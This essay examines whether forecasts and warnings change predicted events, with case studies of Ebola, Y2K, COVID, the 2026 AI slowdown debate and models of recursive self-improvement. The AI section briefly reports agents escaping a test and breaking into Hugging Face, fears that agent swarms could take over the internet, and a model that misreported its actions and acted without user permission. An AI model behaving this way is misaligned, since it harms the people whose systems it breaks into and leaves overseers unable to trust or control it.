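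Almost every couple could help lower the birth rate, and couples did so without anyone's permission, but few people can slow the development of AI directly. Having so few decision-makers may help, since a dozen companies and governments can negotiate more easily than a billion households. But it also means that a few refusals could be enough to make the warning fail.

Interest is the hardest condition to meet, because one actor's restraint may help a rival. A couple who stopped at two children gave no advantage to the couple next door. Suppose, for illustration, that two AI laboratories compete for sales worth 60. They share the sales equally if both race or both hold back, but if only one races, it gets all the sales. Each laboratory that races adds ten percentage points to the risk of a disaster that would cost each of them 100. The table shows one laboratory's expected result.

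| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 30 | −10 |
| It races | 50 | 10 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 10 each, although they would get 30 each if both held back. They may fully believe the warning and still race. An agreement could solve the problem if each side could check that the other was keeping to it.

A frightening enough forecast could also stop the race. Racing brings a laboratory 30 in extra sales, whatever its rival does, and adds ten percentage points to the risk of disaster. If each laboratory believed a disaster would cost it more than 300, the added risk would outweigh the extra sales, and both would hold back without any agreement. But each laboratory counts only its own losses, and most of the harm might fall on other people. Governments could change the calculation by making developers pay for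 more of that harm. Two identical rivals would also change course at the same point, and such a sudden jump can mean that no forecast would remain correct once published.

Real laboratories may care about more than money, and some might hold back if they expected others to. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and those who do the opposite "hermits". Among trackers, expectations are self-fulfilling, as in a bank run. If every laboratory is a tracker, a credible prediction that all will hold back could come true, and so could one that none will.

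Time to act is the one condition for changing a predicted event that a sudden singularity need not rule out. People who believed Vinge's 1993 forecast had 37 years until his outer date of 2030. The speed of the event matters a great deal if people wait for visible signs, but less if they act on the forecast. Waiting is tempting because precautions cost money immediately and early signs are easy to explain away.

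### Forecasts that hurry the event along

Moore's law shows how a forecast can become a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. From the 1990s the chip industry published roadmaps with due dates for each new generation of chips, so companies making lithography machines could have them ready when chip designers needed them. Moore came to describe his law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because firms knew they would lose business if they fell behind it.

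The forecast did not start the trend, which was about six years old when Moore described it. Publishing a target also did not ensure that the industry would meet it. Around 2001 the same roadmaps projected clock speeds above 10 gigahertz by about 2010, but ordinary processors still have not reached that speed. Publishing a target helps when companies know roughly how to make progress and mainly need to coordinate their work and investment. Moore's law is therefore self-fulfilling in Kopec's sense, that making the forecast made it more likely to come true, but not in Merton's, which requires a belief that was false to begin with.

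Forecasts of the singularity helped create some of the companies now trying to build superhuman AI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had read one of Kurzweil's earlier books and become convinced that human-level AI was coming. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. In 2015, before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first.

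That reasoning comes close to the Oedipus effect. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is inevitable and others will be careless with it has a reason to build it first. Each new competitor then gives the others a reason to hurry. Yudkowsky went from promoting superhuman AI to warning that it would probably kill everyone. In 2023 Altman suggested that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, crediting him with helping DeepMind get funding and playing an important part in the decision to start OpenAI.

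How much these forecasts accelerated AI is uncertain. In 2012, academics at the University of Toronto built the image-recognition network that set off the boom, and in 2017, Google researchers working on translation designed the transformer, the basis of today's language models. Neither group needed a singularity forecast to motivate them. Forecasts probably brought money and talent to the field sooner, as population warnings brought money to family planning. But unlike those warnings, the AI forecasts made the predicted event more likely, and anyone who expects reactions to prevent a singularity has to consider these reactions too.

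### What nobody can know yet

Popper had a more general argument against predicting history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his distinction between a conditional prediction ("if X happens, Y will happen") and an unconditional prophecy ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, but human society has none of these properties. He also thought that people mistake trends for laws, although a trend may stop when the conditions behind it change.

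His argument about knowledge has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step matters most. According to Mises Wire, anyone who could predict a future discovery in full would already have made it. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's statement that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

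Popper's argument seems right about the content of a discovery, but people can sometimes predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it is. Moore predicted chips with 65,000 components by 1975 without knowing how to make them. The argument therefore allows rough forecasts of progress, especially over short periods. It is a much stronger objection to predicting an exact date for an event that depends on inventions nobody has made.

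In 2017, the software engineer Christian Perone applied this criticism to Kurzweil in *The same old historicism, now on AI*. He objects to treating exponential trends as laws of history and the resulting forecasts as science, though not to imagining a singularity. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity" and pointed out that domed cities and jet-pack commuting had never arrived.

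Pinker was talking about a lack of evidence. Anyone who goes further and confidently denies that a singularity will come is also predicting the growth of knowledge, because they have to know that nobody will discover how to cause one. Such denials have failed before. In a 1933 speech, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and the first reactor was running nine years later.

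Popper's argument doesn't make a singularity and its absence equally likely. Someone can deny that one will happen next week while assuming very little about future discoveries, but has to assume much more to deny it for the next two centuries. The argument affects conditional claims less, such as Good's claim about what would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine. His guess about the century was a separate claim.

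Objectors face the same difficulty if they expect people to invent a way to control superhuman machines once the danger is clear, because they are predicting an invention that nobody can yet describe. In Harel's story the engineer stops the asteroid, but when the physicist made the prediction, nobody could have known that the engineer would succeed.

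## Warnings and responses: Ebola, the year 2000 problem and AI

Harel's engineer had to invent something to stop the asteroid, but health workers already knew how to stop the Ebola epidemic of 2014. The virus spreads through the body fluids of the sick and the dead, so isolating patients and burying the dead safely would end an outbreak. The epidemic is therefore a fair test of what a warning can do when people have the means to act on it. For each case in this section, the questions are what forecasters expected, what people did, and how to tell whether the response made the difference.

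### Ebola in West Africa

The most alarming forecast came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in September 2014. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues calculated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed, or 1.4 million after multiplying by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 recorded cases. It is fairer to compare this with the 550,000, because both figures leave out unreported cases.

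The model, a spreadsheet, followed each infected person through about six days of incubation and then six infectious days, which included the time before a traditional burial. A patient at home without effective isolation infected an average of 0.3 people a day, or 1.8 over the six days. A patient in a treatment unit infected 0.02 a day, or 0.12 in total. One who had safer care at home, with a safe burial if the patient died, infected 0.03 a day, or 0.18 in total.

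In late August only about 18% of Liberian patients had either kind of safer care, so the average patient infected about 1.5 others and the epidemic grew. With 70% in safer care, the average would drop to about 0.65, and the epidemic would shrink roughly as fast as it had grown. If the expansion of treatment units began on 23 September, new cases would peak at 1,335 a day. With a one-month delay the peak would be 4,178, and with a two-month delay there would be 10,184 new cases a day when the projection ended in January.

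This was a conditional prediction in Popper's sense. CDC's *Questions and Answers* repeated the condition that there would be no additional interventions or changes in community behavior. Meltzer and colleagues also suggested that such projections might be better limited to about three months, although the January figure was for almost five months ahead. They thought the higher figures would become very unlikely once the promised aid arrived.

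CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) checked the forecast against the cases reported by 27 December. The model had forecast about 226,000 cases for Liberia, where 8,012 were reported, and about 7,600 for Sierra Leone, where 9,409 were reported. The same method was therefore 28 times too high for Liberia and about a fifth too low for Sierra Leone, although people in both countries were fighting the epidemic. Because the model could underestimate an epidemic even with a response, it is a poor guide to exactly what would have happened without one. Subtracting 28,600 from 550,000 therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of the lives or cases saved.

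There is still good evidence that people stopped the epidemic in Liberia. Reported cases were about 0.2% of the population, or 0.5% after correcting for unreported ones, so the epidemic did not end for lack of people to infect, except perhaps in some families and neighbourhoods. Something must have reduced the number of people each patient infected. *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV)* (Althaus, 2014) found no such reduction in Liberia by the end of August. Then, according to the CDC, weekly cases peaked at about 600 in mid-September and fell to between 100 and 150 by the end of December. *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) documented the decline in the county that contains the capital, Monrovia. That county had about half of the country's reported cases.

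It is harder to tell which part of the response reduced transmission. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* estimates that the contact networks that spread the virus became about 19% sparser between the summer and the end of the year. It also estimates that each patient infected more than 2.3 people in both Liberia and Sierra Leone until mid-October. After that, the number dropped well below one in Liberia but only to about 1.9 in Sierra Leone. If infections fall in proportion to contacts, a 19% cut would bring 2.3 down to about 1.9, so something else must also have reduced infections in Liberia, most likely isolation and safer burials. But these estimates place Liberia's turning point a month later than the case counts do. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2014) showed that different models gave different answers even about whether Liberia's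 epidemic was slowing.

CDC published its forecast on 26 September, after weekly cases in Liberia had peaked, so the forecast cannot have started the decline there, as a self-defeating prediction would. By then the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency, Liberia's government had ordered the cremation of bodies in Monrovia, and people had watched their neighbours die. The treatment units that the US military built in Liberia opened so late that they treated only 28 Ebola patients. The forecast may have done more good in Sierra Leone, where cases peaked in November.

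The Ebola epidemic supports the claim that people react in time, but they reacted mainly to deaths they could see and only partly to a projection. Anyone who expects a timely reaction to a sudden singularity has to explain what people would see beforehand.

### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is harder to judge because the predicted disaster never began. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. Forecasts for 1 January 2000 ranged from a few wrong invoices to the collapse of power, banking and transport.

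*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending on repairs at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Its estimates of worldwide spending range from $320 billion to $500 billion, though the higher figure came from a magazine journalist. Hundreds of faults appeared after the date change. Some credit card companies charged customers twice, a spy satellite system worked less well for a time, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. None of the faults caused serious disruption, and the committee concluded that the spending had been necessary.

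The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks most Y2K preparation was wasted. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) compares countries that prepared thoroughly with countries that did not. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians worked only on critical systems. Eastern European countries and many small businesses everywhere did almost nothing. Western governments were worried enough to plan to evacuate embassy staff from some of these countries. The date change caused about as few problems there as in the United States.

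The committee admitted that this was "somewhat surprising" and suggested several reasons. Outsiders had known little about how far other countries depended on computers. Latecomers did a lot of work in the last two months of 1999, using tools and experience from countries that had started earlier. Multinational companies had repaired their own foreign operations and pressed their host countries to do the same. Where repairs were late, staff stood by to run systems by hand.

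Quiggin answers most of this well. Italy was full of computers, and countries with older machines should have had more trouble. He asks why Australia didn't also copy other people's repairs, if latecomers could do so cheaply. He would have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest when they failed.

His comparison shows less than it seems to, because it compares a large, early effort with a small, late one, and almost every country with many computers made some effort. It is good evidence that the last tens of billions of dollars bought little, but much weaker evidence about what the first few billion achieved. That early money went to the systems that mattered most and produced the methods that latecomers borrowed.

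Better evidence that people had exaggerated the danger comes from tests of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and medical devices. In early 1999 experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of that year, the committee reports, tests suggested that 0.001% would. This evidence doesn't depend on what happened after the repairs, and it came before 2000, when organisations could still have changed their plans.

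The record of failures is unreliable. The committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre, although reliable news services had described incidents in many of them. Senator Bob Bennett, the committee's chairman, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News. Slate found that no government, company or university had studied afterwards whether the Y2K spending was worthwhile. A House panel concluded that the federal spending had been, but it based this on the fact that private companies had also spent heavily, according to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000).

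That is weak evidence because, as Quiggin argues, companies would have spent heavily whether or not the danger was great. A manager who waited risked blame, and in America a lawsuit, if anything broke, but one who overspent risked almost nothing, since a quiet January would look like success.

### Why a successful response looks like a false alarm

Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that everyone claimed victory after the quiet New Year. Sceptics said there had never been a serious problem. The international Y2K centre credited "millions of dedicated officials, managers, and technicians" (USINFO 2000). The day would have been quiet under either explanation, so the outcome doesn't show which was right.

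If people respond to a warning and no disaster follows, that is only weak evidence that the danger was not real. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that the planned response has a 90% chance of preventing disaster if it is. The response goes ahead and nothing happens. She should now put the chance that the danger was real at 47%. But if a place that did nothing also stays safe, and a real danger would certainly have struck it, the chance falls to zero. If that place instead started late and spent little, and its effort had a 50% chance of working, the chance falls to 31%.

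This is why people who argue about Y2K keep citing Italy. Ebola is easier to judge because the epidemic was already growing and doctors understood how it spread, so researchers could look for the change in transmission and roughly date it. If a singularity failed to arrive, the argument over why would be more like the one about Y2K, but with no comparison like Italy unless some country or company had gone ahead without any precautions.

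A successful response to one warning can weaken the next as much as a false alarm does, because people remember only that experts were worried and nothing happened.

### COVID-19, a warning that came in time

In early 2020 the warning about the new coronavirus was right and came in time, but many governments responded too late. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. Britain ordered people to stay at home on 23 March, more than seven weeks later. By then infections were doubling every three or four days, so a week of uncontrolled growth multiplied them by about four.

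Britain's public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic concluded in November 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, nearly half the total. That figure comes from a model and is open to the same doubts as the Ebola forecast. The estimated reduction is about half rather than three quarters, probably because many people had begun to stay at home before the order.

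Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. Britain, with less than three times as many people, recorded more than 70,000. Taiwan's officials remembered the SARS epidemic of 2003 and had plans ready, so they could act before a local outbreak.

British ministers had weeks of notice, competent advisers and the legal power to act. They waited partly because the precautions were very costly and few people had yet died. By the time the deaths were obvious, the people who would die over the next few weeks had already been infected. Infections were doubling every few days, so a response that took a few weeks was far too slow, even though the growth was an ordinary exponential with no singularity.

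### What companies and governments have done about AI

Warnings about AI became much louder in 2026, and many came from the people building it. In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. He was responding partly to an incident in which OpenAI's software agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports his worry that a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the whole internet in 6 to 12 months. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the development of AI that automates AI research.

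Some restraint followed. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, explains that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

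Anthropic intervened at an earlier stage, before training began. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

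Outsiders cannot easily check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The blog accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic still released one new model ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more on 9 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects also continued, which will make up for part of the delay.

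Governments have moved more slowly. Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, but none is law. One would take 18 months to bring most of its measures into force, long enough for Anthropic to release several generations of models at its current pace.

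A US rule on chips took effect sooner, on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources have told reporters that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to this computing power. The rule could therefore slow AI development in China considerably. But its purpose is to keep America ahead, and a bigger lead could either let American companies slow down or leave them to carry on with less competition.

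The weaknesses that AI models found in current cryptography led to a different kind of response. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027. This makes the surroundings safer before a more capable system arrives, without slowing AI.

### Investment and rivalry

AI companies, like the two racing laboratories, can gain an advantage over competitors by not slowing down, whereas nobody gained one by leaving a payroll system unrepaired in 1999 or letting Ebola spread. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* lists other obstacles to an agreement to slow down. Competition authorities might forbid rivals to coordinate their pace, investors want profits, and Chinese companies are close behind.

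Meanwhile, spending on AI and investment in it have grown. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November, according to Xinhua, double that of a year earlier. About 93% of it came from data centres. Two days later, Anthropic's shares began trading after the largest stock offering on record, which raised about $81 billion. The share price rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches warns against drawing strong conclusions from that rise, since index funds had to buy the stock on the same day, but investors clearly didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster for the business.

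Releases have also come closer together. Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks on 18 November. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported in September that OpenAI would keep refining the cancelled model's underlying system, and the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

The best single measurement of pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was still doing this work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched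 his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

Not all of this is a reaction to forecasts of a singularity. Most buyers of Nvidia's chips want to sell services that already have customers, and they would probably buy many chips even if nobody had predicted superhuman machines. The case also has the same weakness as Y2K, because there is no comparable industry that never heard the forecasts.

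A warning about AI can also intensify the race to build it. Amodei argues that stopping is undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi writes that Anthropic hopes to set an example of responsible practice while staying at the front, and that this leads other companies to copy both its safety measures and its speed. He thinks the result is not worth the added speed if the safety measures are inadequate.

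Even on a cautious count, the responses that speed AI up have so far outweighed those that slow it down. The slowing responses have been one cancelled model, one delay of at least six weeks, stricter release tests, and bills that have not passed. Meanwhile, chip revenue doubled in a year, and the pace of improvement doubled in at least one leading company. New laws could change the balance, but AI does not yet support the objection that people will react in time.

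### Delaying a product and slowing a trend

A single delay pushes every later date back by the same amount but doesn't change the speed of progress. If a company is four years from a dangerous capability and pauses for six weeks, it gets there in four years and six weeks. Working at half the speed would make it take eight years, and working at double the speed would make it take two.

METR's estimate gives a rough idea of how little a six-week pause would slow progress. If Anthropic now makes twice as much progress in a week as it did a year ago, then even if the pause stopped all work, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. That is 77% more than a full year at the old pace. The company would have to pause for half of every year to return to that pace.

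A short delay can still help, depending on how people use the time. Six weeks may be enough to repair a known weakness, much as an extra month would have mattered a great deal in Liberia. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement would probably be needed too.

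A waiting period for each new generation of models could do more than a single pause. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Such a rule would limit the speed of an intelligence explosion. Adding the same fixed wait, however short, to every doubling in the hyperbolic column of the first table makes the total time grow without bound, so the finite-time singularity disappears. With a wait of 60 days, at most six generations could follow one another in a year, even if the design work took no time.

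The rule would not limit how much each generation could improve, and six large improvements a year might still be too many for a government that needs five years to respond. It would also have no effect on anyone who ignored it. Tech Trenches doubts that even Anthropic's 14 days mean much, because safety research is exempt and the company decides which research counts as safety.

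## Whether self-improvement would slow itself down

A compulsory wait between generations of models would matter most if each generation made the next one arrive sooner, as Good's intelligence explosion requires. But a better designer may face a harder design problem, in which case self-improvement could continue for a long time without speeding up, or could even slow down.

### Hanson and More in 1998

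Hanson raised this objection in his own comment for the symposium. He thought many people imagined an engineer repeatedly making itself 1% smarter, with each round taking less time because the engineer had improved. If the task stayed equally hard, the engineer would become infinitely intelligent in a finite time. Hanson argued that the task would get harder, because an engineer who starts with the easiest improvements runs out of them.

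He gave several examples. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so further years of schooling add less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Computers had been making chip engineers more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because the engineers' tasks had become harder too.

Chip design is his best example, since engineers designed each generation of chips on computers that used the previous one. This was already a loop of the kind I. J. Good described, and it produced steady exponential growth. But people still did most of the thinking, and their ability wasn't doubling every two years, so the example shows only that a weak loop did not cause an intelligence explosion.

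Hanson also argued that a one-time gain in thinking speed gives a one-time jump in output, not permanently faster growth. The same would apply to research, even though discoveries build on one another. If every researcher suddenly worked twice as fast, progress would at first be twice as fast, but they would also use up the accessible ideas sooner, and the pace would drift back towards the old one. Researchers would have to keep getting faster to sustain the higher pace.

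Max More doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence. He pointed out that billions of human-level minds already exist, and that cognitive scientists have not yet raised human intelligence to a higher level. He saw no reason why AIs should do better. A very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, and people can already speed up research by dividing it among themselves. He thought large improvements might take decades or even centuries.

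More's comparison leaves out a difference between brains and software. Cognitive scientists can't copy a good brain or test a new design overnight, but computer scientists can do both with programs. In sixty years they went from ELIZA to models that pass for human in conversation, and a human-level AI would continue the computer scientists' work. More's point about experiments is harder to answer, because a thousand copies of a researcher may all have to wait for the same computers.

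### How much harder is too hard

A simple equation helps to separate these claims. Let S be the ability of the best machines to design machines, and suppose that

dS/dt = S^m.

The exponent m measures how strongly today's ability speeds up tomorrow's progress. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1 − m) times as long as the one before. If m = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and if m = 1, every doubling takes the same time. If m = 1.2, each takes about 13% less time, and the total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is only about 7.7 times the length of the first. The table shows how long S takes to grow if the first doubling takes a year.

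| Growth in S | m = 0.8 | m = 1 | m = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a thousandfold | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| a millionfold | 100 years | 20 years | 7.2 years |
| a billionfold | 418 years | 30 years | 7.6 years |

Hanson's objection can be expressed in the same equation. Suppose the work needed to raise a machine's ability S by a further 1% grows as S^h, and the machine's working speed is proportional to S. Its percentage growth rate is then proportional to S/S^h, so m = 2 − h. If the task never gets harder, h is 0 and m is 2, as in the population doomsday equation. Hanson is surely right that h is greater than 0, but growth keeps accelerating as long as h is below 1, that is, if each doubling of ability less than doubles the work needed for the next 1% gain.

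Diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough. Each doubling of ability multiplies the work needed for the next 1% gain by about 1.7 if m = 1.2, and by about 2.3 if m = 0.8. The dispute is largely about which value of m is closer to the truth, and the fact that easy ideas come first doesn't settle it.

Another question is whether m stays fixed. It would fall as the good ideas ran out, and rise if machines took over a step that people had been doing slowly. If m were above 1 for some years and below 1 afterwards, S would climb steeply and then slow down. Growth could start fast even with a low m. If m were 0.8 and the first doubling took a month instead of a year, S would grow a thousandfold in 20 months.

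### Thorstad's five arguments

Thorstad makes the fullest philosophical case for a low m. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he accepts that AI may come close to human intelligence but denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect exponential or hyperbolic growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

He begins by arguing that the claim is extraordinary, meaning improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, so its supporters need very strong evidence. This standard is fair for claims of growth by many orders of magnitude. It applies less to a claim that machines will improve tenfold in a few years, which might be enough to cause a crisis.

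Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are deeper and cleverer. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies kept adding people and money. Thorstad adds that machines will face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

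The semiconductor figure weakens the singularity thesis less than it seems to. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those years, so each doubling raised the effort needed for the next by only about 14%. In the equation, that makes h about 0.2 and m about 1.8. If the engineers' ability had doubled every time the transistor count did, chip progress would have accelerated sharply.

Their ability did not double, and Thorstad argues separately that machines' ability would not either. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of 33 million times, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of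 oil reservoirs. These findings support what Vinge had feared in "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law".

This is the most important of the five arguments, but it depends on the units used to measure improvement. On the Elo scale for chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. If a player's rating rises by the same amount every year, their odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. The equation requires the amount of useful research a system can do in a day, which neither the rating nor the odds measure.

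Thorstad takes his argument about bottlenecks from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest cannot, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. For example, Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that Google's AlphaEvolve system improved a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut training time by about 1%. The routine must have taken up roughly 5% of the training time, so making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that.

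The limit on the overall speedup rises as machines accelerate more of the work, from tenfold at 90% to a hundredfold at 99%. The last few steps to full automation could therefore matter more than all the earlier ones. But some steps will be hard to speed up for a long time. Thorstad doubts, for example, that anyone could make mining, building factories and generating power all thousands of times more efficient overnight.

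Finally, growth meets physical limits. Chips overheat, new plants cost billions of dollars, and the smallest parts of a transistor are only about ten atoms wide. Like Benford's resistive term, these limits show that a ceiling exists but not that it is low. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on far less power than a data centre uses. Better software also gets more from the same chips. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012.

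### Chalmers and Bostrom

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known defence of Good's argument in 2010. He proposed that any gain in intelligence brings a "proportionate" gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. But if each gain were only half the last, so that 10% led to 5% and then 2.5%, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point.

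Chalmers thought the gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. As evidence, he argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before the easy improvements had been made, so it is not evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement. He also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, and Turing's computer could not design anything. Both replies seem right. Chalmers's claim also ignores how long each generation takes to build. If every generation is 10% better but takes equally long, growth is only exponential.

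Bostrom's version, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, does include time. He sets the rate of progress equal to the design effort put into improving a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He then supposes that AI had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance was falling as fast as capacity rose. Once the machine supplies the effort itself, m is 2 and growth is hyperbolic.

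Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, because semiconductor research came to require eighteen times as much. Bostrom's history is mistaken on this point, but correcting it lowers m only from 2 to about 1.8. Thorstad concludes that the corrected record would not support even exponential growth, but this depends on his other claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

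### A model of linear progress from 2012

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), François Chollet, who later created the AI programming library Keras, tried to show mathematically that the self-improvement loop would die out. He thought that science advances linearly even though the number of scientists grows exponentially, and proposed that the growing difficulty of making discoveries cancels out the growing resources.

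To illustrate this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another, and each chose the most valuable set of discoveries they could make with the effort available to them. On average, the first achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called the decline exponential, but these figures hardly fit, since a constant rate of decline would have put the third researcher at 120.

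He then imagined an AI that uses each discovery about intelligence to speed up its search for the next. In his model, each discovery is worth less than the last by a fixed factor, so their total value approaches a ceiling. The AI's speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, so its rate of progress falls towards zero. If its computing power grew exponentially, it could maintain linear progress.

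The ceiling follows from Chollet's assumption that successive discoveries shrink by a fixed factor, and he gave no evidence about how fast they shrink in AI. He acknowledged this, telling readers to treat the model as something from a random blog, and wrote that growth could look exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained. He also described AI's progress since the 1950s as slow and noticeably linear. A few weeks later, the Toronto image-recognition network won the competition that began the current boom.

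### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Researchers have since tried to measure the returns instead of assuming them. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, and calculate r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. In the simplest case r = 1/h, so m = 2 − 1/r. If r is above 1, m is too, and software progress can accelerate without better chips, provided that AI does all the research.

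In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI applied this method to several kinds of software. Their estimates fell on both sides of 1, at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose development is unusually well documented.

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. That gives an m of about 1.17, within a range from −0.5, where progress would slow down sharply, to 1.7, which is close to the doomsday equation. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are partly judgements, since nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research.

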